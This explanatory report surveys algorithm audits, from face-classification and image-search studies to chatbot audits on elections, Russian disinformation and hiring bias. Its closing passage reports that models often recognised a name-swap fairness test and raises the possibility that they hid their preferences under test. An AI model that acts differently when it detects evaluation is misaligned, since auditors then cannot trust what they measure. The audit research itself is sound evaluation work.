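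Images of female construction workers tended to be sexualized caricatures showing women who almost certainly did not do the job, a problem that counting women would have missed. In a second study, participants rated images as more professional and less inappropriate when the person's gender matched the majority in the occupation. Kay and colleagues could not tell whether the images differed in this way or the participants were applying their own stereotypes. They also did not establish whether the skew came from Google's ranking or from the web pages it drew on.

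### Error rates for each group

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) studied misleading averages in *Gender Shades*. They tested face analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of people with lighter skin (80 and 86 percent), so the researchers built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose the parliaments of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because these had many women and, between them, a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist classified each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

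| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The bottom row depends on who is in the photographs. If group g makes up a share w_g of the test set and has an error rate e_g, the overall error rate is

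E = Σ w_g × e_g

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set but only 4.4 percent of IJB-A, a US government test set. If the error rate of IBM's software for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate on a test set with IJB-A's mix of groups would have been about 5 percent instead of 12.1 percent. It would still have misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

Results by skin type or gender alone would also have hidden part of the problem. Face++ made its fewest errors on darker-skinned men, so almost all of its 16.5 percent error rate for darker faces came from errors on darker-skinned women. Auditors therefore now often report results for combinations of traits, known as intersectional groups.

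The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were comparable in quality to the European ones and included both lighter and darker skin. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24 and 36 percent, and Microsoft's software misclassified only darker-skinned women. Only 91 of the 437 South African portraits showed lighter-skinned people, so the near-zero error rates for them are imprecise, but image quality is unlikely to be the main explanation for the gap. The researchers suggested that the training data lacked facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that are more common among darker-skinned women, but the companies had not disclosed their data.

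### Whether naming the companies worked

Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' new software on the same portraits in August 2018. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. They also tested two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent.

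This looks like strong evidence that public naming works, but the comparison lacks a crucial number. To isolate the effect of naming, one would calculate

effect = (change at named companies) − (change at unnamed companies)

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so it is unknown how much their software changed. It may have been improving as fast as the named companies' software, from a worse starting point. Kairos was also a poor control because it had publicly engaged with the *Gender Shades* findings by the time of the test. The large improvement for darker-skinned women does not show that the audit caused the change either, since they had by far the most room to improve.

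The companies had received the paper privately in December 2017, before press coverage began in February, and IBM already had improved results to show at the public launch. IBM may have been responding to the private warning, to the publicity it expected, or to both. The timing makes it likely that the audit as a whole prompted the companies to act, but the follow-up cannot show how much the public naming contributed. Amazon's result suggests that publicity about one company's software does not reliably lead its competitors to fix theirs.

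### Sixty-two audits in four categories

By 2020 there were enough audits to compare. Bandy searched a database of academic papers, added studies found through references and reviewers, and read 123 papers in full. Bandy counted 62 of them as algorithm audits, excluding proposals for new fairness metrics and simulations of hypothetical systems. Only one of the 62 dated from 2012, while 22 were from 2019.

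| Category | What the system does | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Treats or affects people differently because of race, age, gender, location, class or a combination of these | 21 |
| Distortion | Presents media in a way that distorts or obscures an underlying reality | 29 |
| Exploitation | Uses other people's content or sensitive personal information inappropriately | 5 |
| Misjudgement | Makes wrong predictions or classifications | 7 |

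Bandy assigned each study to one category based on its main focus, so the counts show what auditors looked for, not how common each harm is. Bandy and a second coder eventually reached perfect agreement, but on only 12 studies.

Distortion includes misrepresentation but is broader. By this definition, a search engine distorts reality if it gives false information, favors a political side, personalizes results too heavily or changes them often without good reason. Bandy therefore counts the original 2013 version of Hannák and colleagues' study as an audit of distortion, although every page the study's users saw may have been accurate. Bandy lists the Kay study under discrimination, although it also found misrepresentation.

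Bandy also coded how each audit collected its data. Four of the five methods are also on Sandvig and colleagues' list: the code audit, the scraping audit, the sock puppet and the crowdsourced audit. The fifth is the carrier puppet, an artificial user whose actions can affect real people. Lambrecht and Tucker, for example, placed real advertisements for careers in science and technology on Facebook. The ads did not target either gender but reached fewer women than men.

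Sweeney, Kay and colleagues, and Buolamwini and Gebru all used what Bandy calls a direct scrape, meaning systematic queries without artificial users. They could put the group trait in the query, as a name, a job or a face, so they did not need to pose as different users. A chatbot auditor can do the same by changing a name in a prompt. Sandvig and colleagues had expected scraping to be of little use for detecting discrimination because they were thinking mainly of discrimination against the person using the system. Of the 62 audits, however, 25 concerned search and only two language processing, so the methods had hardly been tried on systems that write text.

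### Which reality should be the baseline?

To detect distortion as Bandy defines it, an auditor has to identify the underlying reality, which is often difficult. For example, Bandy reports that Robertson and colleagues found a slight left lean in the news items on Google's results pages, but that Google's ranking moved the average lean of a page slightly to the right. Whether either is a fault depends on what a neutral page would contain, which no official statistic can settle. Chatbot auditors have often had to rely on expert answers instead.

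Even when there is an official statistic, people can disagree about whether a system should match it. Kay and colleagues set out three ways a search engine could choose its images. It could accept or exaggerate stereotypes, match the workforce, or show men and women about equally. They did not endorse any of them. A further possibility is to match the images available online, which would test the ranking alone. Suppose that women make up 80 percent of the workers in an occupation and 80 percent of the people in its image results:

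| Baseline | What counts as a fault | Verdict on these results |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | A share of women that differs from the official figure | No fault |
| Equal representation | A share that differs from half | 30 points too many women |
| Users' expectations | Images that users consider a poor match | Probably no fault |
| Images available online | A share that differs from that in the source pages | Unknown until someone counts those images |

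Users' expectations are the weakest baseline for an audit of stereotypes. Kay and colleagues gave people altered sets of results and asked them to pick an image for a business presentation. People tended to pick someone of the majority gender, and they gave higher ratings to results that fitted the stereotype. A search engine judged against users' expectations could therefore improve its score by exaggerating the imbalance. If the baseline is instead the images available online, a search engine could pass by reproducing the web's skew exactly, and its users would still see a skewed picture.

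Choosing between results that match the workforce and results that show women and men equally is harder. The argument for matching the workforce is that people treat search results as information. In another experiment, participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, then at least two weeks later saw altered image results and estimated it again. Switching from all-male to all-female results would have raised the second estimate by about 7 percentage points. People's first estimates were already fairly accurate, so equal results would make their estimates for a very unequal occupation less accurate, at least in the short term.

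The case for equal representation is that today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, and showing it faithfully may discourage people from entering jobs where they see few people like themselves. Kay and colleagues cite research on television to suggest that repeated exposure could shift beliefs over time, but their own experiment measured only an immediate change in estimates, not career choices. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO* (2015), Munson said that search designers might reach different conclusions but should at least make the choice consciously.

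An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by checking which findings hold under both baselines. If half the workers in an occupation are women but only 45 percent of the images show women, the images underrepresent women under either baseline. They also do so when a male-dominated occupation appears even more male in the images than it is. The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions mainly when results match an unequal workforce, as in the table. Because Kay and colleagues published their data and code, a reader who prefers a different baseline can recalculate the gap for every occupation.

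## The first chatbot audits, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Microsoft added the chatbot Bing Chat to its search engine, and Google released its chatbot Bard the same year. Auditors of search engines could compare two lists of links or count the women in a page of images. But a chatbot writes new text for every question, so auditors had to read and judge each answer. This kept the first chatbot audits small, and their results depended heavily on the rules auditors used to judge the answers.

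### Bing Chat and three elections

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organization in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, tested Bing Chat before the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), they wrote 3,515 prompts that voters might type, with advice from political scientists, computer scientists and journalists. Their software opened a fresh browser for each prompt, using a Swiss or German IP address. Bing often blocked the software with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop automated visitors, so they got through only 867 of the prompts. Repeating those over six weeks gave 5,759 conversations, and 13 coders labeled 1,374 of them.

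Coders marked an answer as a factual error if it contained false information. If they found no error but the chatbot refused, changed the subject or added a disclaimer, they marked the answer as evasive. They counted the rest as accurate. Of the answers, 31 percent contained an error, 39 percent were evasive and 30 percent were accurate. In one case AlgorithmWatch publicized, Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler party at 4 percent in the latest Bavarian polls, when the forecasts that day ranged from 12 to 17 percent. The chatbot also often attributed false figures to news outlets that had published the right ones.

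| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors as a share of non-evasive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |

Bing Chat seems to have made fewer errors in French than in German, but only because it evaded more of the French questions. The last column has its own bias because answers with a disclaimer counted as evasive if they were correct but as errors if they were wrong. The languages are also hard to compare because the researchers used French only for the Swiss election, and questions about Swiss politics may have been harder for Bing Chat to answer.

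Answers to the same prompt varied too. The researchers asked Bing Chat 27 times in German who would become the new member of Switzerland's governing Federal Council. It answered accurately 11 times, evaded the question 3 times and made an error 13 times. When they asked who was running in Hesse, it gave outdated names on August 21, the right ones on August 24 and outdated names again a week later. The errors did not become less common as the elections approached, so a lack of published information is unlikely to explain them.

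Before publishing their first results, the researchers sent Microsoft six of the prompts that had produced bad answers, and Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers. The researchers then reran those prompts along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Bing Chat now reported polls more accurately and correctly described a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet involving the Bavarian politician Hubert Aiwanger. When the researchers asked about Aiwanger with a prompt Microsoft had not seen, the chatbot refused to discuss him. It also kept inventing corruption stories about candidates. The retest was small, but it suggests that Microsoft had fixed particular answers more than the underlying fault. It also means that prompts an auditor has shared with a company no longer fairly show how the chatbot handles similar questions.

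### Refusals in Russian

Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, treated refusals to answer as a possible harm. They first circulated the study in 2023 and extended it to newer models before publication. They asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English about Vladimir Putin and his government, the Russian opposition, and Ukrainian and US politicians. The comparison resembles a résumé experiment in which only the name changes. A chatbot that avoids politics in general should refuse about equally often no matter whom the question is about.

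Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google's search engine returned the information. Its refusals generally matched the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines, according to data leaked from the Russian search company Yandex. An auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone why Bard refused. Google might have restricted political answers in Russian to avoid spreading propaganda, but the effect on a Russian reader would have been the same. An auditor who counted every refusal as a safe answer would have missed the pattern. Later election audits examined refusals as a form of content moderation.

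The chatbots that did answer made false claims more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Bard was more likely than the others to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

### Choosing the questions and the right answers

Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) made the variation in a chatbot's answers from run to run one of the main subjects of *Stochastic lies*. Neither of the previous two audits was designed mainly to measure this. In October 2023 they asked Bard, Bing Chat and Perplexity, a smaller company's chatbot, 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, four times each, which gave 336 answers. They chose these three chatbots because all of them searched the web, which ChatGPT did not yet do for most users.

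Three of the researchers, specialists in Russian disinformation, chose questions about false narratives that the Kremlin had often used. An overlapping team had selected claims in a similar way for an earlier paper, *In Generative AI we Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023). They took 25 statements on five topics, from the Holocaust to climate change, and checked them against scientific sources or fact-checking sites. They then gave ChatGPT and Bing Chat definitions of misinformation and conspiracy theory and asked them to classify each statement. *Stochastic lies* instead used short questions, such as "Was the Bucha massacre made up by Ukraine?", which are closer to what a user might type. The error rates apply only to these 28 questions, because experts chose them rather than sampling at random and nobody outside the companies knew how often people asked chatbots such things.

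The three specialists also needed a baseline for judging the chatbots' answers. Kay and colleagues had compared image results with official labor statistics, but no such statistics exist for questions like whether Ukraine planned to attack Russia. The specialists therefore discussed each question until they agreed on an answer and a source to support it, and included only questions with a clear answer. Like fact-checkers, they published the evidence for each answer, so a critic can challenge a particular baseline without rejecting the whole study.

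*Chatbot prompts and corresponding baselines* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), an appendix to the paper, lists all 28 baseline answers and their sources, which vary in strength. The source for Putin's responsibility for war crimes is an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, which is an accusation rather than a verdict. The source for the answer that Ukraine does not intentionally bomb its own civilians is a news item about a television interview. For six questions, the source is dated 2024, months after the chatbots answered. The baselines may still be right, since most of the facts were older, but a chatbot searching the web in October 2023 could not have found those pages.

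### Keeping everything else the same

The researchers started a new chat for every question so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. Hannák and colleagues had paused between search queries for the same reason. They paused even on Bing and DuckDuckGo, where they had found no carry-over, to treat every search engine alike.

Everyone who entered questions worked at around the same time and used addresses within the University of Bern's network, in case a chatbot adapted its answers to the user's location. Both precautions resemble those in the search audits. But people typing by hand cannot synchronize their questions as precisely as machines can, so a chatbot's search results might occasionally have changed between one person's question and the next.

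They entered the questions manually because the chatbots had no publicly available API, so they also tested what users saw. When AlgorithmWatch later used an API to ask Gemini about German state elections, Google objected that it could not reproduce the answers in the Gemini app or on the website, and that Gemini had blocked election questions in Google's own tests.

Typing prompts by hand limits the size of an audit, so AI Forensics, which had already automated data collection for the Bing Chat study, built a larger system, described in *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines* (2024). Software combined 119 question templates with 512 names, parties and topics, and translated them to produce 11,164 prompts for Microsoft's chatbot. Another program typed the prompts into the chatbot's ordinary web page through servers in different countries. People still had to label the answers,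 which often required expert knowledge.

Four people, three of the authors and a student assistant, each put all 28 questions to all three chatbots, which gave four instances of each chatbot. The closest precedent for this repetition is the control account in a search audit, which Hannák and colleagues used to measure noise and subtract it. *Stochastic lies* reports the noise as a finding, because two people who ask whether Ukraine committed genocide may get opposite answers.

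However, different people ran the four instances, and the researchers could not rule out that the chatbots adapted their answers to each user in some way. If one person had run the whole set twice on the same computer, comparing those two runs with the others would have helped separate random variation from such adaptation.

### From answers to numbers

*Codebook appendix* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) contains six variables, but the researchers used only three in their analysis: accuracy, mention of the Russian version of events and explicit rebuttal of that version. For accuracy, an answer could match the baseline fully, partly or not at all. Coders recorded "no response" if the chatbot refused, wrote about something else or answered in another language. The earlier codebook by Kuznetsova and colleagues had similar entries for whether the chatbot answered and whether the answer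 was accurate.

Coders could also record that a chatbot called a question unclear or debated. The codebook does not specify whether such an answer counted as partly accurate or false, so the coders had to decide case by case. This may be one reason the two coders agreed less about accuracy (a kappa of 0.78) than about the other two variables. They resolved disagreements by discussion. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had one coder read each answer, added a second only when the first was unsure, and reported no kappa.

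Finally, the researchers added up the four instances for each chatbot, which gave 112 answers per chatbot, and compared the totals:

| | Bard | Perplexity | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully matched the baseline | 73% | 64% | 56% |
| Mentioned the Russian version | 47% | 36% | 24% |
| Did not rebut it, as a share of answers that mentioned it | 7.5% | 40% | 35% |

Bard mentioned the Kremlin's version most often but almost always called it false. The last two rows together give the number of answers that repeated the Kremlin's version without rebutting it: about 4 of 112 for Bard, 9 for Bing Chat and 16 for Perplexity. Such an answer could still match the baseline, for example by correctly stating that Russia shot down flight MH17 and adding that Moscow denies it. The researchers regarded this as false balance. That criticism is reasonable when the facts are settled, but a reader of the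 MH17 answer would still have learned who was responsible.

All three chatbots consistently rejected the false claims that Nazis ruled Ukraine and that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre. They did worst on questions about how many Russian soldiers had died and whether the conflict in eastern Ukraine had been a civil war.

Kremlin websites made up less than 1 percent of the sources Perplexity cited, so they were not an obvious cause of the errors. Western news media and nongovernmental organizations made up about 60 percent. The researchers suggested that a model might pick up a false claim from an article that debunks it and leave out the debunking. They did not test this by comparing the answers with the cited articles.

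### Measuring disagreement between instances

To measure how consistent each chatbot was, the researchers used Hamming loss, the share of items on which two sets of labels differ. For instances a and b of the same n prompts,

H(a, b) = (number of prompts with different labels) / n

A loss of 0 means that the two instances received the same label on every prompt, and a loss of 1 means that they never did. Suppose that coders sort two instances of 28 answers as follows:

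| | Instance B fully accurate | Instance B not fully accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance A fully accurate** | 9 | 7 |
| **Instance A not fully accurate** | 7 | 5 |

The labels differ on the 14 prompts for which only one instance was fully accurate. Suppose they also differ on one of the five prompts in the bottom right cell, where one answer was partly accurate and the other false. The Hamming loss is then 15/28, or 0.54. Both instances have the same accuracy, 16 out of 28, so an auditor who compared only accuracy rates would have missed these differences.

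*Stochastic lies* compared four instances each of Bing Chat, Bard and Perplexity, which gives 18 pairs of instances of the same chatbot. The largest difference, which was not typical, was between Bing Chat's first and second instances. Coders gave different accuracy labels to 15 of their 28 answers, which the paper reports as 53 percent. Two instances of Perplexity differed on only one question. One instance of Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, while another called it a realistic possibility.

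Hamming loss counts a change from accurate to partly accurate as heavily as a change from accurate to false, so 53 percent does not mean that Bing Chat switched between accurate and false answers on half the questions. It also does not correct for agreement by chance. In the example above, the instances agree on whether an answer is fully accurate for 14 of 28 prompts, or 50 percent. Two instances that were each accurate on 16 random prompts would agree on 51 percent on average. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would therefore be about zero, meaning that one instance's success on a question would not help predict the other's. The researchers calculated kappa only for their human coders. Calculating it for the instances too would have shown whether each chatbot was at least reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others.

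In the results for rebuttals, two instances of Bard differed on half the prompts, although only about 4 of Bard's 112 answers mentioned the Russian version without rebutting it. In most cases where they differed, one instance had probably mentioned and rebutted the claim while the other had not mentioned it. This difference in content is much less worrying than one instance rebutting a claim that the other endorses.

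### Three error rates for one chatbot

By the end of 2023, researchers had published or collected the data for three audits of Bing Chat, and their results differed by a factor of more than two:

| Audit | Task | Languages | What counted as accurate | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics | Answer a voter's question | German, French, English | No error, evasion or disclaimer | 30% |
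| *Stochastic lies* | Answer a question about the war | English | Main answer matches the baseline | 56% |
| Kuznetsova and colleagues | Label a statement true, false or borderline | English, Russian, Ukrainian | Right label | 67% |

Language probably explains much of the gap between the first two. In English alone, Bing Chat answered 52 percent of the election questions accurately, close to the 56 percent in *Stochastic lies*. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the election coders were stricter. They marked down an answer for a wrong detail or a disclaimer, while *Stochastic lies* assessed only whether the main answer was right.

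Bing Chat's score of 67 percent is only 7 points higher than a program would have scored by labeling every statement false, because three of every five statements in Kuznetsova and colleagues' set were false. *Stochastic lies* has a similar weakness. The baseline is "no" for 17 of its 28 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61 percent and beaten Bing Chat in that study. Real chatbots do not answer this way, but one that is inclined to reject accusations would do well on a list of mostly false accusations. A list with as many true claims as false ones would have made the scores easier to interpret.

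### Disputed baselines and nuanced answers

The most doubtful baseline in *Stochastic lies* is the number of Russian soldiers killed between February 2022 and August 2023. The researchers accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000. They took one end of the range from US officials and the other from Ukrainian officials, although Ukraine is a party to the war and the United States was arming Ukraine. The chatbots gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000. A lower count of confirmed deaths, clearly described as a minimum, would have been useful but would still have failed the test.

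However, this question alone cannot account for the differences between the chatbots. Only 4 of each chatbot's 112 answers were to this question, so regrading all four would change a chatbot's score by at most 3.6 percentage points, while Bard led Bing Chat by 17 points.

An audit that uses a short baseline can also penalize an answer that contains the right facts. For the question "Are there US biolabs in Ukraine?", the baseline is "yes" because the United States supports laboratories there, although Russia's allegation that they develop weapons is false. A chatbot might reply that there are no US biolabs, only Ukrainian ones that receive American support. That answer would describe the same situation and reject the Russian allegation, but the audit could mark it wrong because it says "no" instead of "yes".

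The audit could also miss errors, because the researchers did not check details beyond the main answer. In a later round, they noticed that a chatbot had wrongly dated the full-scale invasion to 2023, but this did not affect the accuracy score because the date was irrelevant to the question. The published rates may therefore be too high or too low as a measure of all false statements. They are better suited to comparing chatbots, since the same rules applied to each, but a chatbot that writes cautiously may still lose more points than a blunt one.

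### When repeated answers are not independent

The researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether the differences in accuracy between the chatbots could be due to chance. The test compares the number of answers in each category with the number expected if all three chatbots had the same mix of results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

They reported a chi-squared value of 20.1, which would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 times. About half of this value probably comes from the five answers, out of 336, that fell under "no response". The team's later results indicate that only Bing Chat failed to answer English questions in October 2023. The expected number of such answers was 1.67 per chatbot, so if all five were Bing Chat's, the category contributed (5 − 1.67)² / 1.67 + 2 × 1.67 = 10. Bard gave 82 fully accurate answers, Perplexity 72 and Bing Chat 63. A test that only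 separates these from all other answers gives a chi-squared value of about 7.1 and a probability of about 3 in 100, which is weaker evidence.

The test also assumes that the 336 answers are independent, as if each came from a separate question. In fact, each chatbot answered the same 28 questions four times. If it rejects the claim about Nazis once, it will probably do so again, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new question would. Sweeney's test of arrest ads had a similar problem with ads for people who shared a first name. For n answers in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the effective number of answers is

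n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 112 answers in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size would be 112 / 2.5, or about 45. The margin of error around Bard's 73 percent would then be about 13 points instead of 8.

Asking each of the 28 questions four times is the right way to test whether the chatbots differed on those questions in October 2023. But it cannot make up for having so few questions if the claim is that Bard handled Russian disinformation better in general, because the 28 then have to represent many others.

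For that broader claim, the chi-squared test could make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is. All three chatbots answered the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower all their scores without changing the gaps between them, while a question that suits only one chatbot changes the gaps. An auditor can account for both effects by taking the share of Bard's four answers to each question that were accurate, subtracting the same share for Bing Chat, and testing the 28 differences. If the differences had a standard deviation of 40 points, for example, the standard error of their average would be 40 / √28, or 7.6 points, and Bard's 17-point lead would be a little more than twice that. The researchers published their data, so others can calculate the real figure.

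### Three languages, seven months later

*Stochastic lies* covered only English, in which chatbots tend to do best. In their follow-up, Makhortykh and colleagues compared answers to the same 28 questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian from October 2023 and May 2024. By then Google had replaced Bard with Gemini, which used a different model. The table shows the share of fully accurate answers in 2023 and 2024:

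| | English | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64% → 75% | 56% → 25% | 96% → 61% |
| Microsoft (Copilot, formerly Bing Chat) | 46% → 64% | 46% → 57% | 64% → 54% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 4% → 82% | 64% → 89% |

Each percentage comes from a single run of 28 questions, and the English column shows that a single run can be misleading. Bard scored 64 percent in the October 2023 run used here, but averaged 73 percent over four runs that month. Measured against the four-run averages, Google's improvement in English shrinks from 11 points to 2, and Microsoft's from 18 to 8. Perplexity's rise from 61 to 96 percent is much harder to attribute to chance, as its four-run average was 64 percent.

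Google's decline in Russian and Ukrainian was also large. In 2023, Bard rejected the claim that the Azov regiment, a Ukrainian military unit, consisted only of Nazis. In 2024, when asked this and similar questions in Russian, Gemini often replied that no definitive answer was possible, and it sometimes cited the Russian position as a reason for doubt.

Refusals account for part of the decline. Gemini gave no usable answer to 21 percent of the Ukrainian questions, whereas Bard had answered them all. In 2024, Copilot gave no usable answer to a quarter of the English questions and a fully accurate answer to 64 percent, so it got only about 11 percent wrong or partly wrong. Perplexity struggled to write in Russian at all in 2023, and the coders recorded 86 percent of its answers as "no response", so its score of 4 percent in that language had little to do with propaganda.

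In 2023, Bard was far more accurate in Ukrainian than in Russian or English, even though there is less Ukrainian than Russian text to train on. The amount of training material therefore does not explain the results on its own. The researchers suggested that Russian answers might suffer from disinformation in the training data or from pressure by the Kremlin. Because they had only the chatbots' outputs, they could not tell these causes apart.

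These numbers are now historical. Microsoft and Google have renamed Bing Chat and Bard and replaced the models behind them, and audits in 2025 found less variation between runs. But language still had an effect in January 2026, when the research group Policy Genome put seven questions based on Russian propaganda to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Euronews (2026) reported that the language of a question affected how likely the answer was to contain disinformation, and that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English.

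## Testing chatbots for discrimination, 2024 to 2026

Other auditors looked for unequal treatment among people who all write in English but differ in race, gender or dialect. Such treatment can cause several kinds of harm, and a test for one can easily miss the others. A hiring tool that rates Black applicants lower causes what researchers call an allocation harm, because it affects who gets a job. A shopping assistant that misunderstands African American English causes a quality-of-service harm, because it works less well for some users. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman does harm through portrayal, even if nobody loses a job or gets a wrong answer.

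### Rating job applicants

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted the résumé experiment to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They obtained applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave a model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to summarize the candidate's qualifications and recommend, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether to hire them. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to screen applicants, so they were testing a plausible hiring tool rather than one the district used.

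They began with the adverse impact ratio, which New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers' auditors to report:

adverse impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the comparison group

Under the New York law, the comparison group is the one with the highest selection rate. Under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio of 80 percent or lower as a warning sign.

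Suppose a tool selects 75 of 300 White applicants (25 percent) and 18 of 80 Hispanic applicants (22.5 percent). The ratio is 22.5 / 25, or 0.90, so the tool passes. If it had selected two fewer Hispanic applicants, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have failed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 1.41, so the result is compatible with either severe discrimination against Hispanic applicants or a strong preference for them. These groups are about as large as those in the Texas data.

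In Gaebler and colleagues' study, the group that GPT-3.5's ratings appeared to favor depended on the cutoff score. If the district had selected only applicants with a score of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have done better than White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants would have done better, and with a cutoff of 3 there would have been almost no difference. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Even precise estimates would not have shown what caused a difference, because one group's applicants might have been better qualified.

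A correspondence test removes that second problem. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns throughout, using 20 full names per group from North Carolina voter records, chosen because they strongly indicated race and gender. Because some colleges also signal race or gender, the researchers replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, chosen at random. They also deleted other clues, such as a reference to a husband. Since every applicant appeared in all eight groups, differences in qualifications canceled out. As a check, the researchers had the models classify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the results matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time.

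The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women somewhat higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than White ones. The gaps were no more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of the research from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports the same pattern for 11 models and suggests that training meant to correct bias may have overcorrected it. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines.

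A correspondence test can also miss discrimination, because a model that ignores names but reacts to other clues about race and gender would pass. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed, and models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text.

### Replications on newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a larger test on 14 models. They wrote pairs of short candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. An AI model then answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favor of White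 names. Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer don't affect the gap.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favored Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no detectable gap. Most of the later models also favored women.

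Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models not to favor White applicants, then overcorrected, and have since moved toward neutrality. But only one of their 14 models dates from 2023, and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite bias in the Texas study, as did other models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The two studies differ in the jobs, the amount of information about each candidate and the form of the answer, and any of these might have reversed the direction of the bias. The evidence that recent models rarely favor White names is much stronger than the evidence that all models once did.

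In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) directly tested whether the form of the question matters. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients by rating each person, making a yes-or-no decision, or ranking four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring decisions, the average gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that reached about half a point in one direction. The average could hide a larger gap in one model. Gao and colleagues had found a one-point advantage for Black names in Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models.

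A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real difference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 places or less. They used only 12 base profiles in each field, so the result may also depend on those profiles.

Their experiment exposed a problem with showing a model several identical applications under different names. The models ranked the applicants equal every time, but they also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The ties therefore don't show whether the models had no racial preferences or had recognized a fairness test and hidden them. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. When the researchers instead mixed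 stronger and weaker applications and balanced the races across them, the models gave this explanation only 2 percent of the time. In these disguised rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or gender that the researchers measured.

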